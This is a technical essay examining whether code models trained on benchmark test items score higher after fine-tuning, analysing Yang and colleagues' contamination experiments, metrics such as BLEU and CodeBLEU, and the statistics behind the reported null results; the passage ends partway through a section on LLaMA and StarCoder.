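# Whether pre-training contamination survives fine-tuning in code models, and what that means for deployment

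## Pre-training, fine-tuning and contaminated test data

A pre-trained code model is a language model trained on a large body of code and text, with no specific task in mind. Programmers use such models to translate a function from one programming language to another, write code from a description, summarise code in a sentence, or find the function that answers a query. Small models, with about a hundred million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), are normally fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of one task, before anyone uses them. Large models are often used without fine-tuning.

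Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are sets of test items with reference answers. Benchmark makers and model developers take much of their code from the same public repositories, chiefly on GitHub, so a model can be trained on the items later used to test it. Contamination is the presence of test items, whole or in part, in a model's training data. It can occur in pre-training or fine-tuning data, and the two cases need separate treatment. Fine-tuning changes the model, so contamination from pre-training may no longer raise its test score. If it still does, the published score overstates how well the fine-tuned model will handle unpublished code.

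### One method's route to the test

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of code benchmarks, print a short Java constructor for a class named `PersianCharFilterFactory`. The constructor hands its settings to the parent class and throws an error if any remain unused. The class belongs to Lucene, an open-source search library that exists in a Java version and a C# port, so the method is public twice over. The two versions differ in small ways:

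```
Java:   super(args);     if (!args.isEmpty())
C#:     : base(args)     if (args.Count > 0)
```

Lu and colleagues built the translation benchmark CodeTrans by matching methods across the Java and C# versions of four projects, looking for the same signature in similarly named classes and directories. This produced 11,800 pairs, from which they randomly drew 1,000 for testing and 500 for development, leaving 10,300 for fine-tuning. Suppose the pair containing the Persian constructor is in the test set.

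In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) released about six million open-source functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, and developers later pre-trained several well-known code models on them. If the collection includes Lucene, or one of the many projects that copy code from others, the Java constructor is now training data. In *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a near-duplicate in CodeSearchNet for 22% of the CodeTrans test items. The C# half is not in this collection, because CodeSearchNet contains no C#.

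Pre-training usually makes several passes over the corpus. An item's exposures are its number of copies multiplied by the number of passes, so one copy and 20 passes make 20 exposures. Fine-tuning then trains the model on the 10,300 other pairs. In the test, the model receives the Java constructor and writes a C# version, which a scoring program compares with the reference. Direct inference skips fine-tuning and tests the pre-trained model as it is.

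### How the models learn

Masked-token pre-training hides some of the code's tokens (names, keywords and symbols) and trains the model to restore them from the text on both sides. For example, the model has to fill the gap in `if (!args.____())` with `isEmpty`. In next-token pre-training, the model sees only the text to the left, so after `if (!args.` it has to predict `isEmpty`, then the bracket, and so on to the end. This difference matters for contamination because, if a training text contains a Java method followed by its C# translation, next-token training on that text is almost the same task as the translation test, while masked-token training is a different task.

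The design of the network also matters. Encoders such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder turn a whole piece of code into vectors, using context from both directions, which suits them to tasks such as code search. Developers usually train them on masked tokens. An encoder cannot write a translation by itself, so Lu and colleagues gave CodeBERT a six-layer decoder that started from random values and had not been pre-trained.

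A decoder, such as GPT-2 or StarCoder, generates one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. An encoder-decoder, such as CodeT5, combines an encoder for the input with a decoder for the output, and its developers pre-train both.

Full fine-tuning continues the training on a task's own examples and updates every parameter. Lightweight fine-tuning leaves most of the pre-trained parameters as they were, which saves memory and computing time. There are several ways to do it:

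- Layer freezing fixes the layers nearest the input and trains only the rest.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fixes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and a rank of 8, that means training 12,288 numbers in place of 589,824.
- Prefix tuning fixes all the original weights and trains a short run of extra vectors, which the model processes ahead of the input at every layer.

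Lightweight fine-tuning methods presumably preserve more of what a model stored during pre-training, including test items, but only experiments can show whether they do and by how much.

### Four forms of contamination

A corpus can contain a whole test item or only part of one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish four forms of contamination in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, the study that compares them all experimentally. The table shows one line of the constructor in place of the whole method.

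| Form | What the pre-training corpus contains | Where it arises in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | `if (!args.isEmpty())` in a Java file, and no C# version | Translation into a language that the corpus lacks |
| Output only | `if (args.Count > 0)` in a C# file, and no Java version | Public code for which a benchmark maker later writes a fresh description |
| Both but apart (unpaired) | `if (!args.isEmpty())` in one file, `if (args.Count > 0)` in another | A method and its unit test in separate files |
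| Paired | `if (!args.isEmpty())`, a separator, then `if (args.Count > 0)`, all in one text | A comment directly above the function it describes |

Only paired contamination gives the model the link between a question and its answer, and how often it occurs depends on the task. Yang and colleagues note that equivalent code in two languages rarely shares a file, so for Java-to-C# translation they had to create pairs by joining the two methods with a separator. Pairing is normal for tasks that connect code with English, because programmers write comments next to their functions. Hernández López and colleagues give the example of a small Python function, `round_if_near_integer`, which appears in both the test set of a summarisation benchmark and CodeSearchNet. CodeT5's pre-training on CodeSearchNet also included generating descriptions from code, which is close to the benchmark's task.

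### What the scores measure

Most experiments on this question score a model by the overlap between its output and the reference text. The oldest such score is BLEU, which researchers took over from the translation of human languages. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's runs of $n$ tokens that also occur in the reference, counting no run more often than the reference contains it. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

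where $BP$ is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, for an output of $c$ tokens and a reference of $r$. Authors report the result on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

The reference line `if (args.Count > 0)` has eight tokens. A model might instead write `if (args.Count != 0)`, which does the same job because a count is never negative. This version shares 7 of 8 single tokens with the reference, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 59.5 out of 100. The condition in `if (args.Count < 0)` can never hold, yet that line also scores 59.5. An exact copy of the reference scores 100. In a longer method, one changed token lowers the score less, but the equivalent and broken versions still score the same, and both score below an exact copy.

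*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2019) reports a real Java-to-C# translation that did not compile but had a BLEU of 0.673 out of 1. The system had split a constructor's call to the parent class between the signature and the body. Across the translations that developers rated by hand, the correlation between BLEU and correctness was 0.583. As a baseline, Lu and colleagues got a BLEU of 18.54 out of 100 on CodeTrans by submitting the Java code unchanged.

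Two variants of BLEU try to make it work better for code. Unrelated programs in the same language share many token sequences, such as a closing bracket followed by a semicolon. CrystalBLEU removes the most frequent sequences before computing BLEU. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of code generators, removes the top 500, as is usually recommended. In *CrystalBLEU*, Eghbali and Pradel (2022) found that this method separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times better than earlier scores did.

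CodeBLEU, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, introduced, is a weighted sum:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The second term gives extra weight to keywords such as `int`. The third compares the two programs' syntax trees, which represent their grammatical structure. The fourth compares data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which. Ren and colleagues show why the fourth term is needed with a function that should return a mean but returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU is 95.47 and its syntax match is a perfect 100, but its data flow differs.

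For summaries in English, authors often add ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference appears in the output as the same words in the same order, with gaps allowed. Code search needs a different kind of score because the model ranks existing functions instead of writing text. One such score, mean reciprocal rank, is the average across searches of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. If the right function comes first, second and tenth in three searches, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 53.3 on a scale of 100.

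Tests passed is the share of outputs that run correctly on a set of unit tests; with one attempt per problem, it is called pass@1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for it partly because wrong programs from their model often had higher BLEU than working ones. It is now the usual main score for code generation. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for instance, relies on pass@1 and uses CodeBLEU only to monitor training. The score is only as strict as the tests, though. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many test cases to HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

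Contamination can raise a model's BLEU or CodeBLEU score without increasing the number of working programs it writes. These scores measure overlap with the reference text, so a model that has memorised the reference scores higher than one that writes an equally good translation in other words, even though the two tie on tests passed. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) lists CodeTrans among the benchmarks that come without tests, so nobody can simply rerun the CodeTrans comparison using tests passed.

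### Two controlled comparisons

The cleanest experiment trains two models alike, except that only one of them gets the test items in its pre-training data. These are the contaminated model and the clean model. The corpora should be equal in size, so that the contaminated model does not simply get more data. Hernández López and colleagues started both corpora from the same 100,000 snippets, then added 29,000 that overlap with the benchmarks to one and 29,000 that do not to the other. Both models then go through identical fine-tuning and face the same contaminated items $T$, the test items that occur in the pre-training data. Writing $S(M, T)$ for the score of model $M$ on $T$, the contamination gap is

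$$G(T) = S(M_{\text{contaminated}}, T) - S(M_{\text{clean}}, T)$$

Fine-tuning is partly random, for instance in the order of the training examples, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds and test whether the gap is large relative to the variation between runs. A gap that fails this test may still be real but too small to detect with five or ten runs.

A positive gap is not yet evidence of a misleading score, because the added items may have taught the model something of general use. Translation shows how easily this could happen. Put 1,000 C# methods into a corpus that otherwise contains only Java, and the contaminated model learns some C# before fine-tuning, while the clean model learns none. It might then translate every method better, including methods that neither model has met. The check is to compute the same gap on comparable unseen items $U$. Inflation is the part of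 the contamination gap that the unseen items do not match, $G(T) - G(U)$. With invented scores:

| | Contaminated items (contaminated / clean model) | $G(T)$ | Unseen items (contaminated / clean model) | $G(U)$ | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 70 / 64 | 6 | 63 / 63 | 0 | 6 |
| Case B | 70 / 64 | 6 | 69 / 63 | 6 | 0 |
| Case C | 70 / 64 | 6 | 65 / 63 | 2 | 4 |

The contaminated items alone show the same six-point difference in both cases. In case A, the difference is entirely inflation, and a buyer who expects 70 on new code will get 63. In case B, the model really is better, and its score of 70 is close to the 69 it reaches on new code.

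The absence of a score gap does not prove that fine-tuning erased anything, because a model can retain memorised items without exploiting them. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce or recognise a training item, while exploitation is the gain in task score, after fine-tuning, on items that were in its pre-training data.

Training two models from scratch is affordable at a hundred million parameters but too expensive for most teams at 15 billion. A team can instead compare one existing model's scores on seen and unseen items, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. In case A, the clean model scores 64 on the contaminated items and 63 on the others, though none of the contaminated items were in its training data. Someone with only the contaminated model would compare 70 with 63 and report an effect of seven points, when the actual effect is six. Case A is invented, but a code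 search experiment by Hernández López and colleagues found a similar difference. Even the clean model scored some tenths of a point higher on the items that overlap with CodeSearchNet.

Yang and colleagues address the difficulty problem by making each unseen item from a seen one. They rename functions and variables consistently in the input and the reference, for example changing `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`, and leave the logic and data types unchanged. This keeps length and structure nearly constant, but the new names may be less natural than the ones a programmer chose, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to memory. Renaming also leaves some traces of the original, and any that the model still recognises would make the measured difference too small.

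## RoBERTa and GPT-2 with test data injected, then fully fine-tuned

Yang, Lin and colleagues first reported their comparison of the four forms of contamination in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* (2025). The final version, *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, appeared in October 2026 at ISSTA, a software testing conference. The team put test items in the pre-training data of two small models, fine-tuned both heavily, and found that none of the four forms raised scores significantly. The experiment can rule out large effects on some tasks but not on others, and one of the two models performs so badly that its results are weak evidence.

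### Swapping test items into the corpus

The two models are RoBERTa, an encoder with 125 million parameters that learns from masked tokens, and GPT-2, a decoder with 150 million that learns to predict the next token. Yang and colleagues took only the designs and pre-trained both from random starting values, because the published weights might already have absorbed test items from elsewhere. Each model learned from a single programming language, either the Java part of CodeSearchNet (just over 160,000 functions) or about 250,000 Python functions. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on six tasks:

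| Task | Pre-training language | Fine-tuning and test data |
|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | Java | CodeTrans |
| English to Java | Java | CONCODE |
| Java to English summary | Java | TL-CodeSum |
| Python to Java | Python | AVATAR |
| English to Python | Python | a synthetic set from the company Gretel AI |
| Python to English summary | Python | code-docstring-corpus |

The researchers pre-trained the clean model on the original corpus. For the contaminated model, they replaced randomly chosen functions with an equal number of test items. In the Java-to-C# task, the input-only run included the Java halves of the 1,000 test pairs, and the output-only run included the C# halves. The unpaired run included both halves as separate texts, and the paired run included each pair joined together.

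The researchers pre-trained the models for 20 passes over the corpus in batches of 32. They then fine-tuned them for 50 passes over each task's training examples (10,300 for CodeTrans and 100,000 for CONCODE) and kept whichever version scored best on the validation items. The fine-tuning code was adapted from CodeXGLUE, which adds a new decoder to an encoder. They repeated every experiment five times.

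### The results, and the reasons offered for them

Paired contamination should have the best chance of raising scores. These are the CrystalBLEU scores on the four tasks that produce code, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Task | Model | Contaminated | Clean | Gap | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | RoBERTa | 76.09 ± 0.26 | 76.00 ± 0.18 | +0.09 | 0.345 |
| | GPT-2 | 30.94 ± 0.02 | 30.88 ± 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.300 |
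| Python to Java | RoBERTa | 55.78 ± 0.56 | 55.38 ± 0.35 | +0.40 | 0.155 |
| | GPT-2 | 14.09 ± 0.10 | 14.29 ± 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.992 |
| English to Java | RoBERTa | 13.24 ± 0.38 | 13.24 ± 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| | GPT-2 | 1.32 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.64 | +0.28 | 0.087 |
| English to Python | RoBERTa | 27.87 ± 0.24 | 27.56 ± 0.20 | +0.31 | 0.071 |
| | GPT-2 | 1.67 ± 0.24 | 1.56 ± 0.20 | +0.11 | 0.071 |

The CodeBLEU results are similar, with one larger gap on English to Java, where RoBERTa scored 37.35 against 36.15, but its runs varied by about a point. On Java summaries, RoBERTa reached a BLEU of 39.06 against 38.68, and GPT-2 scored 2.80 with or without the test items. None of these differences is significant by the p-values Yang and colleagues report.

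The other three forms of contamination had no larger effect. An earlier version of the study scored the models by BLEU and METEOR, which also credits synonyms and different forms of the same word. Input-only and output-only contamination changed those scores by at most about 1.5% in either direction, and unpaired contamination mostly changed them by less than half a percent.

Yang and colleagues attribute all three results to the model never having learned which output belongs to which input. A model that saw only the inputs had no outputs to learn, one that saw only the outputs had no inputs to match them to, and one that saw both saw them separately, with nothing linking them.

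This reasoning fits tasks that connect English with code, because a description and a function have few words in common. It fits code translation less well, because the two versions of a function can share many words. Both versions of the Persian constructor contain the same class name, a parameter called `args` and the error message "Unknown parameters", so a model that had memorised the C# half could in principle recognise the Java half. The scores show no sign of this. RoBERTa's BLEU was 86.29 with the C# halves in its pre-training data and 86.11 without them, and GPT-2's was 36.97 with them and 37.16 without.

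The researchers did not test the small models on comparable unseen items, so they could not have distinguished inflation from a general gain in C#. This matters little because the whole gap is close to zero. Fine-tuning trains both models on 10,300 other C# methods, which probably makes the extra thousand redundant.

The input-only result is hard to interpret because the clean model may have seen some of the inputs too. Besides the overlap with CodeTrans, Hernández López and colleagues found near-duplicates of 13.6% of the TL-CodeSum test items in the full CodeSearchNet. Yang and colleagues used a much smaller part of CodeSearchNet, so the overlap in their corpus is probably lower.

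Yang and colleagues' conclusion differs from that of Jiang and colleagues, who had earlier reported that input-only and output-only contamination raised GPT-2's scores on English-language tasks. Yang and colleagues object that the earlier study used a single model and compared averages over three runs without a significance test. They add that questions and answers in English resemble each other more than the input and output of a code task do.

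### Why masked-token training might leave nothing to exploit

The missing link cannot explain the results for paired contamination, because the data included that link. For RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues point to the pre-training task, because filling gaps in a text is unlike anything the model has to do in the test.

During pre-training on the joined text of the Persian constructor, RoBERTa might have to restore a hidden `Count` in the C# half. It can see the whole Java method and the rest of the C# method on both sides of the gap, so it can often find the answer without having memorised anything. In the test, it receives only the Java method and must produce the entire C# version.

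RoBERTa is also trained to predict each token less often. At the usual masking rate of 15%, a given token is hidden about three times in 20 passes, while GPT-2 has to predict it all 20 times.

The new decoder is a further obstacle because it generates the C# code but was added after pre-training, so it was not trained on any test pair. Anything the encoder memorized about the C# version can reach the output only through the vectors it computes from the Java method. Fine-tuning trains the decoder to read those vectors on 10,300 other pairs, none of which rewards retrieving a memorized translation.

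All this is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. RoBERTa cannot write a translation before fine-tuning, so the researchers had no simple way to show that it had learned the injected items. They could have compared how well the contaminated and clean encoders fill gaps in those items. Without such a check, RoBERTa's result may mean either that fine-tuning removed the advantage from contamination or that contamination never gave it one.

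That explanation does not apply to GPT-2, whose next-token training on paired texts closely matches the test. Yang and colleagues attribute GPT-2's result to fine-tuning, because the same contaminated GPT-2 clearly outscored the clean one without it. GPT-2 had therefore learned something useful from the injected items, but the advantage was no longer detectable after 50 passes of fine-tuning.

### How much contamination the models received

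Each injected item occurs once in the corpus, so it had 20 exposures. In the unpaired runs, each half had 20 exposures. Lu and colleagues count 164,923 Java training functions in the filtered version of CodeSearchNet, so the 1,000 CodeTrans items make up 0.6% of the corpus and the 2,000 CONCODE items 1.2%. These shares double in the unpaired runs, which contain twice as many injected texts.

The models saw far more examples in fine-tuning than contaminated items in pre-training. Pre-training included 20,000 exposures to the 1,000 CodeTrans items, while 50 fine-tuning passes over 10,300 examples gave 515,000 exposures, about 26 times as many. For CONCODE, there were 40,000 exposures in pre-training and 5 million in fine-tuning, or 125 times as many. Both ratios would be lower if the kept version came from before the fiftieth pass, as it may have. Even so, the result applies to heavy fine-tuning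 and not to a team that trains for three passes on a few hundred examples.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the contaminated part of their corpora is small, but reply that real benchmarks are small too: HumanEval has 164 Python functions, and ClassEval-T has 282 pairs of classes. As far as the share goes, the reply is fair and understates the case. Even at a thousand tokens each, HumanEval's functions would make up less than a millionth of a trillion-token corpus, far below the 0.6% in theirs.

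A real corpus may contain the same item dozens or hundreds of times. The experiment tested only one number of copies, so it cannot show whether the effect of 200 or 2,000 exposures would also disappear after fine-tuning.

The learning rate, 0.00001, may also matter. It was a fifth of the initial rate Hernández López and colleagues used to pre-train their own contaminated models, and smaller steps normally leave a weaker trace of each item.

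### GPT-2 hardly learned some of the tasks

This GPT-2 is weak compared with published results on the same benchmarks. Its clean version has a CodeBLEU of 33.97 on Java to C#, while Lu and colleagues got 42.71 from phrase-based statistical translation, a method that predates neural networks in this field. On English to Java, the clean version scores 7.47, while Lu and colleagues' GPT-2 scored 29.69.

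The small pre-training corpus can explain only part of the shortfall. CodeGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2, scored 32.71 after Lu and colleagues trained it from scratch on 1.6 million Java methods, about ten times as many. But their recurrent network, an older design, scored 26.39 with no pre-training. A score of 7.47 after 50 passes over 100,000 examples suggests something went wrong in the fine-tuning or in how the model generated its output. The scoring is probably sound, since RoBERTa's CodeBLEU of 84.20 on Java to C# lies between the 83.07 and 85.10 that Lu and colleagues report for comparable encoders.

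A model has to be able to do a task before anything it has memorised can show up in its output, even though a low score leaves plenty of room for a memorised answer to raise it. The clean GPT-2 has a BLEU of 17.72 on English to Java but a CrystalBLEU of only 1.04, so nearly all its overlap with the references consists of sequences found in any Java program, and almost nothing in its output is specific to the question. Percentages are also misleading at this level. The rise from 1.04 to 1.32 is 27%, but both scores are useless, and the clean runs varied by 0.64.

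RoBERTa does the tasks well, but nobody has shown that it learned the injected items. GPT-2 did learn from them, but after fine-tuning it does some of the tasks so badly that the absence of a gap is weak evidence. Its most informative results are on translation, where its scores are poor but well above zero.

### The smallest gap that five runs can detect

The variation between runs indicates how large a gap the experiment could have missed. With five runs on each side and roughly normal variation, a gap must be around 1.8 standard deviations for a one-sided rank test at the 5% level to detect it about 80% of the time. For a two-sided test, the gap must be rather more than two standard deviations.

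For RoBERTa on Java to C#, the standard deviation is about 0.22 points, so the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 0.4 points of CrystalBLEU. Suppose the contaminated model reproduced some references word for word and did no better than the clean model on the rest. Each perfect answer would raise an average item's score by about 24 points, so 17 perfect answers among the 1,000 test items would produce a gap of 0.4. The experiment therefore had a good chance of detecting such recall, and the contaminated model did not recite the test set wholesale.

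The limits differ widely between tasks. The table below gives RoBERTa's paired results on CodeBLEU, with a 95% confidence interval for each gap calculated from the reported means and standard deviations:

| Task | Gap | 95% interval | Smallest reliably detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 0.20 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| English to Java | 1.20 | −0.5 to 2.9 | 2.1 |

Comparing such gaps with the differences that decide rankings helps show whether they matter. On Java to C#, CodeBERT beat the next-best model tested by Lu and colleagues by 2.0 points of CodeBLEU. Inflation of half a point would not reverse that order, so the translation result comes close to showing no practically important effect. On English to Java, CodeGPT beat GPT-2 by 3.0 points, and RoBERTa's results are still compatible with inflation of 2.9 points, so the generation result leaves the question open.

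On English to Python, RoBERTa and GPT-2 have the same four standard deviations: 0.24 and 0.20 for CrystalBLEU, and 0.14 and 0.15 for CodeBLEU. Models this different are unlikely to match on all four, so one set is probably a copying error, and any detection limit for this task is unreliable.

### One-sided tests under a two-sided label

Yang and colleagues describe their significance tests as two-sided, so the tests should detect gains and losses equally. Many of the p-values they report cannot come from a two-sided test.

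The p-values match a rank test, which uses only the order of the ten scores. Ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, all equally likely if contamination has no effect. The probability that all five contaminated runs score highest is then 1/252, or 0.004. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The paper reports p-values of 0.004, and values such as 0.992 and 1.000 for clear losses, as a one-sided test for gains would produce.

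Not every row follows this pattern. The CrystalBLEU, CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L values fit a one-sided test, while the BLEU values for summaries fit a two-sided test.

A one-sided test is more likely to detect gains than a two-sided one, so the lack of significant gains on the code tasks makes the null result firmer. The smallest p-value among the paired code results is 0.057, for GPT-2's CodeBLEU on English to Python, and it would roughly double in a two-sided test.

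One summarization result went the other way. With paired contamination, RoBERTa's BLEU on Python summaries rose by 1.13%, or about 0.4 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.095. The one-sided test used for the other scores would give about 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. This is weak evidence on its own, because two models, six tasks, four forms of contamination and two scores make 96 comparisons, and a few would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. But the claim that no comparison reached significance depends on which test the researchers applied to each row.

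Some losses would be significant in a two-sided test. GPT-2's drop from 14.29 to 14.09 on Python to Java has a one-sided p-value of 0.992, or about 0.03 two-sided. A one-sided p-value of 1.000 means that every clean run beat every contaminated run, and its two-sided equivalent is 0.008. These losses more likely come from chance differences between the two pre-trained models, which the test does not account for, than from contamination. It is hard to see why a few test items in the corpus would make a model worse on those same items.

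The label also affects the results for the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. Several of these models' gains have a p-value of 0.048, which would be 0.095 in a two-sided test.

### One clean model in every comparison

Pre-training also varies with the random seed, which affects the initial weights, the order of the texts and, for RoBERTa, the choice of masked tokens. Two models pre-trained on the same corpus with different seeds would not score exactly alike after fine-tuning. To measure this variation, a researcher has to repeat the pre-training as well as the fine-tuning.

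Yang and colleagues say that they repeated all experiments five times, but not whether this included pre-training, and the answer is not clear from the roughly 3,500 GPU-hours they report. They may have repeated pre-training, because the five contaminated GPT-2 runs on Java to C# had a standard deviation of 0.74 BLEU even without fine-tuning. Either the runs came from different pre-trained models, or the model chose its output tokens partly at random.

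If there was only one pre-training run per corpus, the five fine-tuning runs measure only the variation between seeds, and the study compares one contaminated model with one clean model. The true uncertainty would then be larger than the standard deviations suggest, and the detection limits above would be too optimistic.

In addition, all four forms of contamination share the same clean results. If the clean model happened to score low, every contaminated model would appear slightly better. The four null results are therefore not four independent confirmations. RoBERTa's BLEU scores on five of the tasks show what this can look like:

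| Task | Clean | Output only | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 86.11 | 86.29 | 86.22 | 86.18 |
| Python to Java | 69.78 | 69.83 | 70.14 | 70.09 |
| English to Java | 40.77 | 41.07 | 40.98 | 40.86 |
| Java to English | 38.68 | 39.04 | 38.61 | 39.06 |
| Python to English | 37.09 | 36.99 | 37.06 | 37.5 |

On the three tasks that produce code, all nine contaminated scores are above the clean score for the same task. This could be a small real effect that five runs cannot detect, or the clean model could have scored slightly low by chance. Comparing the contaminated models with each other helps to distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the clean score. If RoBERTa were exploiting stored answers, paired contamination should give the highest score, but on Java to C# and English to Java it gives the lowest of the three. This fits a chance error in the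 shared clean score better than inflation from contamination.

Two comparisons fit inflated scores better. On Python summaries, the paired model leads the clean model and the other contaminated ones by at least 0.4 points, a gain with a one-sided p-value of 0.048. GPT-2 shows a similar order on Java-to-C# translation, where the paired model has a BLEU of 37.43, the clean one 37.16 and the output-only one 36.97. Both gaps are too small to affect a choice between models. Pre-training the paired and clean models again with several new seeds would show whether the gaps are real.

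## The same GPT-2 with little or no fine-tuning, and two larger models

After full fine-tuning, the contaminated GPT-2 scored no better than the clean one. This could have been because the model had learned nothing from the injected items, so Yang and colleagues tested the pre-trained models with paired contamination by direct inference, without fine-tuning. The contaminated model beat the clean one on all six tasks. On Java-to-C# translation, it scored 34.83 on CrystalBLEU against the clean model's 21.03, and 41.48 on CodeBLEU against 10.00.

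The earlier version of the study gives BLEU scores for every task:

| Task | Contaminated | Clean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 22.47 | 17.76 | 4.71 |
| Python to Java | 29.43 | 20.02 | 9.41 |
| English to Java | 4.72 | 2.15 | 2.57 |
| English to Python | 7.17 | 4.04 | 3.13 |
| Java to English summary | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Python to English summary | 2.64 | 2.24 | 0.40 |

The reported p-value is 0.012 in every row. Under the usual approximation to the rank test, this means that every contaminated run beat every clean run.

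The gaps are not all inflation. The clean model had seen no C#, and its BLEU on Java to C# is slightly below the 18.54 that unchanged Java code scores. The contaminated model could have learned some general C# from the injected pairs, and also learned to follow a Java method with a C# one, so the 13.8-point gap in CrystalBLEU is an upper limit on inflation. Testing both models on the 500 CodeTrans development pairs, which the team had not injected, would have given a better estimate.

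The paper's percentage gains are also easy to misread. The largest, 314.8%, is a rise in CodeBLEU from 10.00 to 41.48, and it is so large mainly because the clean model could barely do the task.

### Fine-tuning on 500 examples

To find when the gap disappears, the researchers cut the fine-tuning set to 500 examples and trained for 0, 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 passes, with five runs for each setting. On Java to C#, the contaminated model was significantly ahead after 0, 1 and 5 passes but not after 10. On English to Java, its lead was no longer significant after 5 passes. Across all six tasks, the lead mostly lasted until about the fifth pass and then faded. A team that trains for three passes on a few hundred examples is therefore in the range where contamination still raised GPT-2's scores.

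Yang and colleagues attribute the fading gap to the "abundant underlying knowledge" that fine-tuning provides and to practice in what the task demands. The graded test counts against the first explanation, because the gap faded when only the number of passes over the same 500 examples increased.

The number of updates to the model's parameters is therefore a better candidate. At a batch size of 32, which the team used in pre-training, one pass over 500 examples takes 16 updates and ten passes take 160. A single pass over the full CodeTrans training set takes 322. If the number of updates is what matters, the gap on Java to C# would have disappeared during the first of the main experiment's 50 passes.

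The test does not prove this, because the team never varied the amount of data while keeping the number of updates constant. Twenty passes over 500 examples take about as many updates as one pass over 10,000, so comparing the two would show whether fresh examples weaken the effect faster than repeated ones. The learning rate matters too, since a few large updates can change a model more than many small ones.

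### A dip in both models' scores

On almost all the tasks, both models got worse at first and recovered later. This is surprising because they were tested on the same task they were being fine-tuned for. Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning conflicted with pre-training, in which GPT-2 had mostly learned to continue Java with more Java, or Python with more Python, and that it had to unlearn this before it could translate or summarise. The clean model's dip on Java to C# may have a simpler explanation. Java-like output already scores about 18 BLEU points, and a model loses those points if it stops writing Java before it can write C#.

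Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a similar early disruption. Their model answered questions about invented people almost perfectly, but its accuracy on those questions fell to about 10% within 150 updates of training on questions about other people. Retraining it briefly on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, so the model had kept the facts. The GPT-2 gap might likewise fade before the memory behind it does. The comparison is loose, though, because the drop in their experiment was on an old task and GPT-2's was on the new one.

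### Losing the lead or being caught up

A gap can close because the contaminated model gets worse or because the clean one catches up. These are the translation scores before and after full fine-tuning:

| Task and score | Contaminated model | Clean model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C#, CrystalBLEU | 34.83 → 30.94 | 21.03 → 30.88 | 13.80 → 0.06 |
| Java to C#, BLEU | 22.47 → 37.43 | 17.76 → 37.16 | 4.71 → 0.27 |
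| Python to Java, BLEU | 29.43 → 48.74 | 20.02 → 48.67 | 9.41 → 0.07 |

On Java to C#, the CrystalBLEU gap closed mostly because the clean model improved, which accounts for 72% of the change. The other 28% came from the contaminated model, which did worse on the same 1,000 items after 50 passes of training. This fall suggests that it lost some of the answers or stopped producing them.

In BLEU, however, the same model improved by 15 points. CrystalBLEU ignores the most common token sequences, so fine-tuning may have improved the general form of the C# while costing the model some of the specific names and calls it had memorised. But the scores before fine-tuning are strange. Removing common sequences normally lowers a score, as it does for the fine-tuned models, yet the untuned contaminated model has a CrystalBLEU 12 points above its BLEU. Perhaps it ran on past the end of the method and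 produced strings of brackets and semicolons, which BLEU counts as errors and CrystalBLEU mostly ignores. The two sets of scores also come from different versions of the study, and the team may have handled the outputs differently. I would not put much weight on the fall. <br>

On Python to Java, both models improved a great deal, and the clean one improved more. The clean model seems to have caught up, but the contaminated one may also have lost some of its memorised answers. If it had kept them and added the new skill, it should still have been ahead, unless it remembered only functions that both models could now translate anyway. Scores for each function would settle this by showing how well the contaminated model still translated the ones it had got almost perfect before fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues report only averages.

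### LLaMA and StarCoder

The two larger models are LLaMA, a general model with 33 billion parameters, and StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion. Both date from 2023, and the researchers chose them partly because their training data is public. The researchers had no clean model to compare against, so they gave each model 100 functions from its own training data and renamed copies of the same functions. Each model got one worked example in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

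With paired contamination, scores on the original items were higher by 5.62 to 21.82% for code generation and by 6.50 to 18.43% for summarisation. The BLEU scores in the earlier version show what such percentages mean in points:

| Task | LLaMA, original / renamed | StarCoder, original / renamed |
|---|---|---|
| English to Java | 35.16 / 30.75 | 35.27 / 32.84 |
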